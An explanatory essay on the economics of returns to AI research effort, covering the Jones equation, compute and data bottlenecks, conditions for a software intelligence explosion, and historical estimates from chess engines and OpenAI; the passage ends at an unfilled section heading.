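# Returns to AI Research Effort When Compute and Data Grow, and When They Do Not

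## What returns to research effort measure

Returns to research effort, a concept from the economics of growth, measure how much a technology improves when more work goes into improving it. For AI, the question is how much better AI software would become if the number of AI researchers doubled, and whether the answer would differ if their computers and data did not double too.

Returns to research effort are especially important in AI because AI systems can do some of the research themselves. Companies already use them to write code, analyse papers and generate training data. If AI systems come to do all of the research, a company will be able to add researchers by running more copies of a program, much faster than anyone can build chip factories. Progress could then speed up because better AI does more research, or slow down because the easy discoveries are made first, depending largely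 on the size of the returns.

### Better software and what goes into it

Measuring returns to research effort requires a measure of progress. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, defines software progress as a fall in the training compute (the number of operations used to train a model) needed to reach a given level of capability. Better algorithms or better data can cause this fall. If a model needed 100 units of compute last year and a new method reaches the same capability with 25, the method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, and software efficiency has risen fourfold. The developer can then use less compute to reach the same capability or the same compute to train a stronger model. Below, A stands for software efficiency.

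Research effort, E, is whatever raises A. It includes at least cognitive labour and experiment compute. Cognitive labour is the work of choosing questions, designing experiments, writing code and interpreting results, whether a person or an AI system does it. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test ideas. Some models also include data.

Experiment compute is easy to confuse with other uses of the same chips. Training compute goes into one finished model, and a company can hold it steady while running many more small experiments. Once AI systems work as researchers, the compute that runs them supplies cognitive labour, and chips used this way are not available for experiments. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that the computing power needed to train a frontier system could afterwards run probably hundreds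 of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second.

How much extra researchers help therefore depends on whether they can do without extra chips. In a bakery whose only oven is always full, a second baker adds little, because bakers and ovens are complements, meaning that a shortage of one limits the use of the other. A gas oven and an electric oven are substitutes, because more of one makes up for less of the other. Whether cognitive labour and experiment compute are closer to complements or substitutes is disputed. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle the question with data from four AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

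### The Jones law of motion

Most work on the subject starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe productivity in whole economies. Others have since applied it to computer hardware, farming and medicine, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied it to several kinds of software. It reads:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

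The growth rate is proportional, as in "30% a year", and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent β measures how quickly a field's ideas get harder to find as A grows. When β is 0.4, each doubling of A reduces the growth from a given research effort by about 24%, since 2^(−0.4) is about 0.76.

The exponent λ represents crowding among researchers who work at the same time. Crowding reduces the returns to added effort because people duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. With λ at 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of research. With λ at 0.5, doubling the effort raises the speed by only 41%, and doubling the speed takes four times the effort.

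The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio of the two exponents, λ/β. When effort and software efficiency both grow steadily, r also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. This is because the growth rate of A is constant only if E^λ · A^(−β) is constant, which requires β times the growth rate of A to equal λ times the growth rate of E. Researchers usually make a quick estimate of r by dividing the two growth rates. If effort grows at 20% a year and efficiency at 30%, r is 1.5.

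The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, all the effort the field has put in to date, doubles once. Each doubling of cumulative effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r, which is about 2.8 when r = 1.5 and about 1.4 when r = 0.5.

Even when r is above 1, ideas are getting harder to find, because β is positive in all these examples. Suppose a field has used 10,000 researcher-years and r is 1.5, ignoring crowding. The next 10,000 researcher-years double the cumulative total and multiply efficiency by 2.8. The 10,000 after those raise the total by only half and multiply efficiency by 1.8. With a team of constant size, the percentage growth rate of efficiency falls over time, whatever the value of r.

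A field can double its cumulative effort by hiring more people or by having the same people work for longer, but crowding makes hiring less effective. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, so that r is 1.25, and that the field starts from very little. Doubling the team over the same period makes the resulting software 2.4 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. Giving the original team twice the time makes it 5.7 times as efficient, because crowding only affects people working at the same time. The definition by cumulative effort agrees with λ/β when there is no crowding or when effort grows exponentially. As Eth and Davidson note, the number of AI researchers and their funding have grown more or less exponentially, so the two definitions roughly coincide for past data.

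### When AI systems do the research

The value r = 1 is a threshold only when AI systems do the research, so that progress in software adds to research effort. When people do the research, more researchers bring more progress at any positive value of r.

Eth and Davidson explain this with a toy example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two systems. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two systems need three months to write. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four systems need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce grows, because the number of papers required grows faster. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two systems write them in a month and a half, and if the requirement keeps rising by half, the third doubling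 takes just over a month. In theory, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. If the requirement exactly doubles each time, every doubling takes the same time, which corresponds to r = 1. Tripling corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and rising by half to about 1.7.

The general case takes one substitution. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, research is fully automated and a fixed stock of compute, c, runs all the AI researchers. Effort is then proportional to software efficiency, E = c × A, because software that is twice as efficient gets twice as much research work out of the same chips. Putting this into the Jones equation gives:

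growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β (equivalently, if r > 1) and more time if λ is smaller.

| λ | β | r | Growth rate after each doubling of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.8 | about 8% slower |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | about 7% faster |
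| 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | about 15% faster |
| 1 | 0.33 | 3 | about 59% faster |

Two rows of the table have the same r, 1.25, but their pace differs by a factor of two. The value of r determines whether the pace rises or falls, but the size of the change also depends on λ, because the exponent λ − β equals λ × (1 − 1/r). Worked examples that leave out crowding, such as Eth and Davidson's, therefore show larger speedups and slowdowns than the same r would give with crowding.

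Just above the threshold, growth accelerates only gradually. Suppose the first doubling after automation takes a month and λ is 0.5. After three months, software is 9.4 times as efficient if r is 1.25 and 6.8 times as efficient if r is 0.8. An observer with noisy data might well be unable to tell the two cases apart. The gap is clearer later, since a thousandfold gain takes about seven and a half months with the higher r and fifteen with the lower. By the fifteenth month, the equation with the higher r also gives infinite efficiency, which no real technology can reach. Long before that, software would approach the limit of what a fixed amount of hardware can do, and r would fall towards zero.

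Progress can also be fast while it is slowing, because r bears mainly on whether progress accelerates. With r at 0.7, no crowding and a first doubling that takes a month, Eth and Davidson calculate five doublings, roughly a thirtyfold gain, in a little under a year. They think this might be comparable to the recent yearly improvement in frontier systems from software and hardware together.

### The software intelligence explosion

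In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates without additional hardware because AI systems improve AI software. In the simple model, this happens when r exceeds 1. The opposite case is often called a "fizzle".

Forecasters care about the software-only case because hardware would otherwise limit the pace of progress. Chip factories take years to build, and many proposals for governing AI rely on this. They would track who owns large clusters, or require safety tests above a certain amount of training compute. Eth and Davidson point out that rapid software progress would quickly make such thresholds outdated, and that dangerous capabilities could appear before anyone had prepared for them. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, add that economic and military power might become concentrated in a few companies or countries,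 perhaps before most of the world knew what was happening. The software-only model holds hardware constant as a deliberate simplification. Eth and Davidson expect hardware to keep growing, which would make an explosion more likely than the model implies.

The model leaves out much of what would happen in a sudden jump in research effort, and its users know this. Jones wrote the equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, whereas automation could multiply cognitive labour by orders of magnitude within a few years. Only crowding limits the effect of such a jump in the equation, and the limit is weak. At λ = 0.5, a millionfold increase in effort speeds up progress a thousandfold, so software that had been doubling every six months would double in under five hours, which is less time than many experiments take to run. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative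 by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current level of software limits how much extra effort can achieve at once. This avoids the implausible result but is harder to fit to data.

Another difficulty is that, for the loop to close, A has to be the amount of research work that a given amount of compute can run, while most of the data describe the compute needed to train a model. Epoch AI warns that the threshold of 1 does not carry over exactly to such data. The simple model also includes only more copies of AI systems, not more capable ones, and as Ho and Whitfill remark, unlimited copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would change little. Eth and Davidson address this by counting an improvement in capability as a doubling if it adds as much cognitive output as doubling the number of copies would. This definition preserves the algebra but leaves open how to measure such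 a doubling.

### Estimates from one setting, forecasts for another

The most serious problem concerns E, research effort. In the closed loop, effort means only cognitive labour. But over the years used to estimate r, computing power for experiments, the size of the largest training runs, and the supply of good training data all grew along with the number of researchers. Erdil and colleagues give growing experiment compute as an example of an input that an estimate can miss. Anyone who divides the growth of software efficiency by the growth in researchers alone credits the researchers with everything the other inputs contributed.

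The forecast concerns a world in which those inputs no longer grow together. Cognitive labour grows enormously, but the stock of chips stays fixed, so experiments and training runs have to share a constant amount of compute. Once AI systems surpass human experts, people can no longer supply most of the better data, and the systems have to produce it themselves. Such a forecast needs to replace r with the fixed-compute return, which is the value that applies when cognitive labour grows and experiment compute does not. Nobody has been able to measure this return directly from the historical record because, as Eth and Davidson acknowledge, all the measurements of AI software progress come from a period of rising computing power. For this reason, they cut their best guess for r roughly in half.

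A correction of that size can reverse the forecast. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, considers the possibility that algorithms would have improved only half as fast if the compute for each training run had stayed constant. That would halve r. An estimate of 1.5, which implies accelerating progress, would fall to 0.75, which implies that each doubling of software efficiency takes longer than the one before.

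## How a fixed input lowers the return to the others

To find the fixed-compute return, one has to separate researchers from the chips they experiment on. Economists do this with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. For research effort it has the form:

E = F(K, L)

Most models assume that doubling both experiment compute (K) and cognitive labour (L) doubles research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that this assumption is harmless because research effort has no natural unit and the exponent λ accounts for any departure from the assumption.

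If only one input grows, effort grows by less. Over small changes:

growth rate of E = γ × growth rate of K + (1 − γ) × growth rate of L

The weight γ is the percentage by which research effort rises when experiment compute rises by 1%. If γ is 0.5, hiring 10% more researchers without buying more chips raises research effort by about 5%.

Company budgets are some evidence of the weights. A company that wants to minimize the cost of its research moves money between chips and salaries until the last dollar spent on each brings the same benefit. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of spending then equals its weight. If companies misjudge the benefits, their budgets still reflect what they believe the benefits to be.

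### When compute's weight stays constant

The simplest assumption is that γ never changes, however many researchers share the same chips. This gives the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard tool in economics:

F(K, L) = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

When AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, cognitive labour grows in proportion to A, as before, but experiment compute, K, stays constant. Research effort is then proportional to A^(1−γ), and the Jones equation becomes:

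growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ(1−γ) − β)

Progress accelerates if the exponent is positive, which means that λ(1 − γ) must be larger than β. Dividing by β turns the old condition, λ/β > 1, into:

(1 − γ) × λ/β > 1

When compute is fixed, a compute share of one half cuts r in half, so r must be above 2 before the cut for an explosion to occur. That threshold rises to 3 with a compute share of two-thirds and to 5 with a share of 0.8. Eth and Davidson used judgement to lower their range for r from roughly 1–4 to 0.5–2, which matches the cut from a compute share of one half.

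In the Cobb-Douglas function, adding labour always increases research effort, even when compute is fixed. If labour and compute have equal shares, a hundred times as many researchers produce ten times the research effort, and a million times as many produce a thousand times the effort. Each additional researcher adds less than the one before, but with enough of them research can reach any speed.

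### When compute and labour are complements

Many people doubt that last implication. If ideas need testing, a billion researchers with one chip will mostly wait. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function allows for this:

F(K, L) = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 (ρ is negative) and substitutes when σ is above 1 (ρ is positive).

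Whitfill and Wu put this function into the Jones equation. They count cognitive labour as the human researchers plus A × K_inf/c, where K_inf is the compute that runs AI researchers and c is the compute that one of them needed at the start. Everything except A stays fixed. In the notation used so far, with β positive in the first two rows, they obtain these conditions for an explosion:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort as A grows | Condition for an explosion |
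|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | grows in proportion to A | λ/β > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | grows in proportion to A^(1−γ) | (1 − γ) × λ/β > 1 |
| σ below 1 | approaches a fixed maximum | β < 0 |

With substitutes, cognitive labour eventually dwarfs experiment compute, and the compute term hardly matters. The full return, r, applies again.

When labour and compute are complements, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Only the compute term remains, so research effort can never exceed γ^(1/ρ) × K. Once effort reaches this limit, progress accelerates only if each discovery makes the next one easier (a negative β). Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a human team of constant size could then set off an explosion.

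These conditions describe the very long run, and they change abruptly at σ = 1, although actual progress would not. With equal weights and σ = 0.99, research effort cannot exceed 2^99 times its starting level, a limit too high for anyone to notice in practice.

At the opposite extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as depending only on experiment compute, partly because this is plausible and partly because it simplifies the link between compute and capabilities. In this model, adding labour while compute is fixed produces no progress. As the paper acknowledges, this assumption rules out a software-only explosion, so its forecasts are not evidence against one.

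### The ceiling on speed

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the maximum research effort to calculate a maximum rate of progress. If both inputs equal 1 today and have equal weights, research effort is also 1. If K then stays at 1 while L grows without limit, the labour term approaches zero. With ρ at −0.4, effort approaches 0.5^(1/−0.4), or 0.5^(−2.5), which is about 5.7. With ρ at −0.2, the limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32. If there is no crowding, progress is proportional to effort, so unlimited researchers of unlimited intelligence could speed it up at most about 6 times in the first case and 32 times in the second.

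The approach to the ceiling is slow, particularly when ρ is close to zero. The table shows research effort as a multiple of today's:

| Cognitive labour, as a multiple of today's | Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 32 | 5.7 |

Forethought considers a ρ of −0.2 little different from a ρ of 0 in the early stages of an explosion, when total cognitive labour is 10 to 1,000 times what people contribute. At 1,000 times, however, a ρ of −0.2 already gives only a third of the research effort that Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) predicts.

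The ceiling also depends heavily on the weights, which Forethought set equal for convenience. With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6 if compute's weight is two-thirds, and rises to 243 if it is one-third. Crowding lowers the speed limit further, because the pace depends on effort raised to the power λ. With λ at 0.5, the limits of 32 and 5.7 fall to 5.7 and 2.4. Estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, and whether they apply to AI research is disputed.

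Acceleration ends well before research effort reaches its ceiling. When the inputs are complements, labour's weight falls as labour becomes more plentiful, and the fixed-compute return at any moment is r times that weight. Suppose r is 3, ρ is −0.2 and labour's weight starts at one half. The return is 1.5 at first, so progress speeds up. By the time software is 32 times as efficient, labour's weight has fallen to one-third and the return to 1. Research effort is then only 4.2 times its original level, and progress slows from there.

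With ρ at −0.4, the turning point comes after a 5.7-fold gain in efficiency. This may explain Epoch AI's claim, whose origin puzzled Forethought, that an elasticity of 0.7 (a ρ of about −0.4) would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Research also cannot sustain the pace it reaches at the ceiling, because effort is constant there and the growth rate falls, as it does for a human team of constant size.

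### When better software makes experiments cheaper

All of these results hold K fixed, but researchers need chips only to run experiments. Forethought argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Eth and Davidson give the example of a future in which anyone can train a system like GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on a laptop. Every researcher with a laptop could then run experiments of that size.

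If this is right, both inputs grow with software efficiency:

E = F(A × K, A × L₀)

L₀ is the cognitive labour available at the start. Because doubling both inputs doubles effort, A factors out, giving E = A × F(K, L₀). Research effort is again proportional to A, so the condition for an explosion is still λ/β > 1. This holds for any value of σ, so even inputs that cannot replace each other cause no bottleneck if they grow together.

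As software improves, the compute needed per experiment may also fall more slowly than the compute needed to run an AI researcher. Let q be the percentage by which the number of possible experiments rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the fixed-compute return becomes r × (1 − γ + γq). With r at 2.5 and both γ and q at 0.5, the return is about 1.9, compared with 1.25 if the compute needed per experiment does not fall. If the inputs are complements and q is below 1, the slower-growing input eventually limits progress, and the return tends towards r × q, which is 1.25 in this example. An explosion is therefore possible with complements and a fixed stock of chips, provided that the compute needed per experiment falls fast enough.

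The full return applies only if efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for running AI researchers, which is far from guaranteed. A method that halves the compute needed to run a finished model doubles the number of AI researchers that the same hardware can run, but it does little for an experiment that trains a new model. Epoch AI warns that software progress elsewhere might not greatly reduce the compute that experiments need, in which case the simple model overstates the case for an explosion.

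Experiments on models of a fixed capability also have to remain useful. Whitfill and Wu consider a version of their model in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training run. The number of such experiments is:

x × (experiment compute / training compute)

The factor x accounts for learning from smaller runs. If experiments a thousandth of the full size are just as informative, x is 1,000. Suppose a company has 300 units of experiment compute and trains its best model with 100, so it can run three full-size experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, its experiment compute can do twice as much, but the new full-size model also represents twice as much effective computation. The company can still run only three full-size experiments, so software efficiency cancels out and the second input is fixed.

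A large but constant x raises the number of experiments only once, and Whitfill and Wu note that it leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged. For the number to keep growing, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the behaviour of large models from small ones. Alternatively, the company could stop making its best model more capable for a while and use the efficiency gains to run more experiments. The main dispute about compute bottlenecks is how far small experiments can replace large ones.

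### Data as a third input

The same reasoning applies to any number of inputs. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort as the average growth rate of all the inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. Their inputs are human researchers, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers.

The following example adds data to compute and labour, and all its numbers are invented. Compute has a weight of 0.5, labour 0.3 and data 0.2, and r is 2.5. The return in the closed loop is r times the weighted sum of the inputs' percentage growth for each 1% growth in software efficiency.

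| Inputs that grow with software | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, labour and data, all as fast as software | 2.5 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) | 2.5 |
| Labour only | 2.5 × 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Labour, and AI-made data at half labour's percentage rate | 2.5 × (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2) | 1.0 |

Progress accelerates in the first row and slows down in the second. In the third, AI systems also produce data, which grows by 5% whenever labour grows by 10%. That is just enough for steady exponential growth.

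The exponents λ and β are the same in all three rows, so ideas are equally hard to find in each. Returns are more favourable when inputs scale because more of the research effort responds to better software. A forecaster who measures a return of 2.5 while all inputs are growing and applies it to a case where only labour grows overestimates the return by more than a factor of three.

The mistake might go unnoticed for a while. If λ is 0.5, β must be 0.2 for r to equal 2.5. Each doubling of software efficiency then raises the growth rate by 23% in the first row, lowers it by about 3% in the second and leaves it unchanged in the third. After a few doublings, the growth rates in the second and third rows would still be similar.

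In the example, inputs grow because software improves. Chips that a company would have bought anyway also speed up research, but they do not strengthen the feedback from software to research effort. The example also uses constant weights, as in the Cobb-Douglas function. If the inputs are complements, the weight of whatever stays fixed rises over time, and the returns in the second and third rows fall towards zero.

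### Three roles of data

Adding data to the formula for research effort accounts for only one use of data. Suppose a company pays mathematicians to write 10,000 difficult problems with checked solutions. Its researchers might use the problems to compare two training methods, and they might also train the next model on them. If that model reaches last year's test scores with half the training compute, measured software efficiency will double, even if the algorithm is unchanged.

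In the first use, data is an input to research and belongs inside F. Like experiment compute, it helps people or AI systems find out what works. A shortage of data lowers the return to cognitive labour, as in the invented example.

When a model trains on the problems, data is an input to the model itself. Cunningham and colleagues treat a model's capabilities as the result of algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data, and those capabilities then contribute to research. If data is scarce, researchers can find better algorithms as easily as before, but those algorithms do less to improve the next generation of AI systems that do research, so the feedback loop weakens at that step. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an uneven shortage, in which AI systems become very good at optimising algorithms while a lack of data holds back their other abilities.

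In its third role, data is part of software. Eth and Davidson count techniques for obtaining high-quality data as software, along with model architectures and training algorithms. Better data is then a product of research that raises A itself, and a growing scarcity of good data appears as a higher β because further improvements become harder to find.

Arguments about data go wrong when they confuse its different roles. Someone who says that AI researchers will match the tenfold efficiency gain that earlier researchers achieved treats data as a product of research. But part of that gain may have come from money spent on human experts, which makes data an input as well. Someone who says that algorithmic research will stall because the internet is running out of new text mistakes a limit on training material for a limit on research. A model that includes better data in A and also lists data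 as an input to F will count the same problems twice unless the two are kept separate.

### Feedback over time

A production function is static. It gives the research effort that a certain amount of compute and labour produces this month, but an explosion depends on how this month's progress changes next month's inputs. In a CES function with ρ at −0.2, research effort hits a ceiling of 32 if the number of possible experiments is fixed. If experiments instead become cheaper as fast as AI researchers do, then with the same σ there is no ceiling, and the full r applies.

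Cunningham and colleagues handle this by adding up every route by which better software affects further improvement. They ask how much the absolute amount of improvement per month, rather than its percentage rate, rises when A rises by 1%. Progress accelerates if the answer is more than 1%. For the Cobb-Douglas case with experiments that become cheaper at rate q, the sum has three parts:

(1 − β) + λ(1 − γ) + λγq > 1

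The first part is the direct effect of existing software on the search for more. The second comes from software adding AI researchers, and the third from software reducing the compute each experiment needs. With invented values again (λ = 0.5, β = 0.25, γ = q = 0.5), the parts are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.125. They add up to 1.125, so progress accelerates. Without the third part, the sum is exactly 1.

A similar calculation is possible before AI systems do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and chips have all roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For progress to sustain itself, a one-point rise in the index would have to increase research effort by at least 15%. Staff at the AI company Anthropic reported that its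 models had made them about four times as productive, which is around 9% per point since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is too high, but that the true figure is rising. The estimate is of little use for predicting the coming years, because the share of research that AI systems do is changing.

The strength of the loop can also change because AI improves some parts of the software and not others. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute that training needs, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they cut its compute to zero, total efficiency only doubles. The resulting acceleration is temporary, and Cunningham and colleagues call it a "growth spurt".

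Bottlenecks can themselves loosen as AI improves. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works this out for AI research. The model divides research into many tasks that are complements, some of which only people can do. If AI labour were unlimited, the most research the whole system could produce would be:

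human labour × (human-only share of tasks)^(−1/(1−σ))

In this formula, σ describes how easily one research task can replace another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. The ceiling on output is then about 6 times what people could produce alone if they still have to do half of the tasks, and about 370 times if they have to do a tenth. The ceiling is finite at any given moment, but progress can keep accelerating if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough.

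Efficiency also has to improve, because AI systems that can do more kinds of tasks still run on a fixed number of chips. Tadepalli therefore calculates one return for the spread of AI to new tasks and another for efficiency, with central estimates of 3.45 and 1.07. The lower return determines whether progress accelerates. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs across the published evidence, though Tadepalli does not treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the process.

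The difficulty of dividing up research creates another limit that can change over time. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) extends the idea that current technology limits how much extra effort can achieve at once. In its model, the effective amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the inputs or the technology for using many of them at once, such as tools that coordinate teams of AI agents.

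The outcome then depends on how quickly that technology improves. If it keeps up with the growth in research inputs, the usual condition on r holds. If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research inputs, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. A measured r above 1 is compatible with all three outcomes.

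Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period to find the group size at which additional agents begin to duplicate each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that size increases as the tools improve.

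## Estimates made while every input was growing

Published estimates of r come from historical records, not experiments. A researcher picks a kind of software and compares how fast its efficiency rose with how fast research effort grew. The results range from slightly below 1 to well above it, and much of the spread comes from decisions about what to count as effort and progress.

### Chess engines and other software

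The most detailed records come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. When its developers adopt a change, they estimate how much it adds to the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. They also know how much the rating rises when the program gets more computing time. Erdil and colleagues used this relationship to convert rating gains into compute-equivalent gains, so a change that raises the rating as much as doubling the computing time counts as one doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes.

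Epoch AI's summary of the work gives the resulting estimate of r as about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, each doubling of cumulative effort makes the program about 1.8 times as efficient. The range within two standard errors is 0.53 to 1.13, so a return above 1 is still possible.

A test consists of games between the changed program and the old one, so the number of tests mainly measures experiment compute. The estimate comes from a project whose testing capacity kept growing, so it doesn't show what would have happened if more developers had proposed changes while the number of tests stayed the same, which is what matters for the fixed-compute return.

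Erdil and colleagues also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), SAT solvers (which look for a way to make a logical formula true), and linear programming (a mathematical method for making the best use of limited resources). The median estimate of r was above 1 in all four fields, but none of the differences from 1 was statistically significant.

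These four estimates use much less data. For each field, the only measure of progress was an average growth rate over several years, and the measure of effort was the number of people who had published relevant papers. Erdil and colleagues began with a wide range of plausible values for r and narrowed it using that one growth rate. Epoch AI gives more weight to the Stockfish estimate because a single data point isn't enough to test whether the Jones equation fits a field.

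"Efficiency" also means different things in different fields. In computer vision it means the compute needed for training, and in reinforcement learning it means sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill. The threshold of 1 refers to a third measure, the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can run.

Returns to research still look unusually high in software. For the whole US economy, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated an r of about 0.32, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated their analysis. At 0.25, doubling cumulative research effort raises productivity by only 19%.

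### Two estimates for language models

Ho and Whitfill extended this work to language models in 2025. They first measured effort by the number of papers on deep learning and natural language processing. Their central estimate of r was above 1, and higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning, but very uncertain. They also point out that some earlier estimates put λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of research. This implausible result arises because one average growth rate contains too little information to determine λ and β separately. Their ratio, r, may be more reliable.

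For their second estimate, Ho and Whitfill used the growth of OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. If software efficiency grows at a constant rate, r is that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort, which is the weighted average of the growth in compute and in staff:

r = growth of A / [γ × growth of K + (1 − γ) × growth of L]

They used these values, in which the growth rates are natural logarithms:

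| Quantity | Value | Growth per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (K) | 1.3 | 3.7-fold | OpenAI's yearly spending on compute |
| Staff (L) | 0.85 | 2.3-fold | OpenAI's staff numbers |
| Software efficiency (A) | 1.1 | 3-fold | Estimates of the fall in training compute for language models |
| Compute's weight (γ) | 0.67 | – | Compute's share of research spending |

Research effort then grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold. If compute is fixed, only labour contributes to growth in research effort, and its weight of 0.33 reduces the return to about 0.32. With λ at 0.5, the growth rate of software efficiency would then fall by about 22% each time efficiency doubled.

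Compute's weight comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, giving compute a 59% share. When Ho and Whitfill counted only research staff, included their equity and used a broader definition of research spending, compute's share rose to about 75%. They used the average of the two shares. Using the higher share instead of the lower one reduces r only from 0.99 to 0.93, but it reduces the fixed-compute return from 0.40 to 0.23.

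The rate of software progress matters even more. Ho's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published a few months after this calculation, was that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using the tenfold rate and leaving every other number unchanged raises r to 2.0 and the fixed-compute return to 0.66.

Some estimates are higher still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks at how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. For each level, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least training compute. The resulting rates are roughly 16-fold to 60-fold a year. The table shows what each rate would imply if OpenAI's inputs had produced it:

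| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r | Fixed-compute return (γ = 0.59) | Fixed-compute return (γ = 0.67) | Fixed-compute return (γ = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 16-fold | 2.4 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 60-fold | 3.6 | 1.50 | 1.17 | 0.86 |

(The values of r are for γ = 0.67.)

With the central compute share, efficiency would have to grow about 33-fold a year for the fixed-compute return to reach 1. The last two rows probably overstate the return, because a developer catching up can copy methods others have found, and because the progress came from the whole field while the inputs came from one company. Even so, forecasters could reach very different conclusions depending on which published rate of software progress they chose.

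The measures of input have problems too. Ho and Whitfill measured compute by OpenAI's spending on it, but a dollar buys more computation each year. If it bought 35% more each year, the growth rate of compute would be 1.6 instead of 1.3, and r would fall from 0.96 to 0.81. Total spending also covers compute that serves customers and trains finished models, so it tracks experiment compute only if experiments kept a constant share of spending.

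### Research outside the companies

Both methods leave out some of the research that language models benefit from. For example, most language models use residual connections, which carry information past a layer of the network unchanged. Research in computer vision inspired this technique, and a count of language papers leaves that research out. OpenAI's staff numbers exclude the academics whose ideas the company uses.

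Leaving out an input biases r only if that input grew at a different rate from the rest. Ho and Whitfill think that staff and compute probably grew more slowly in academia than at AI companies. Including academia would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise r. If half of the relevant effort came from universities and grew at 0.4 a year (both numbers are invented), total effort would have grown at about 0.78 a year, and r would be 1.4 instead of 0.96.

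The bias is smaller if academic ideas rarely work in the largest models, which Ho and Whitfill consider possible. Including rival companies' research effort would lower r if that effort grew faster than OpenAI's and OpenAI learned from it.

### Why past growth cannot separate the inputs

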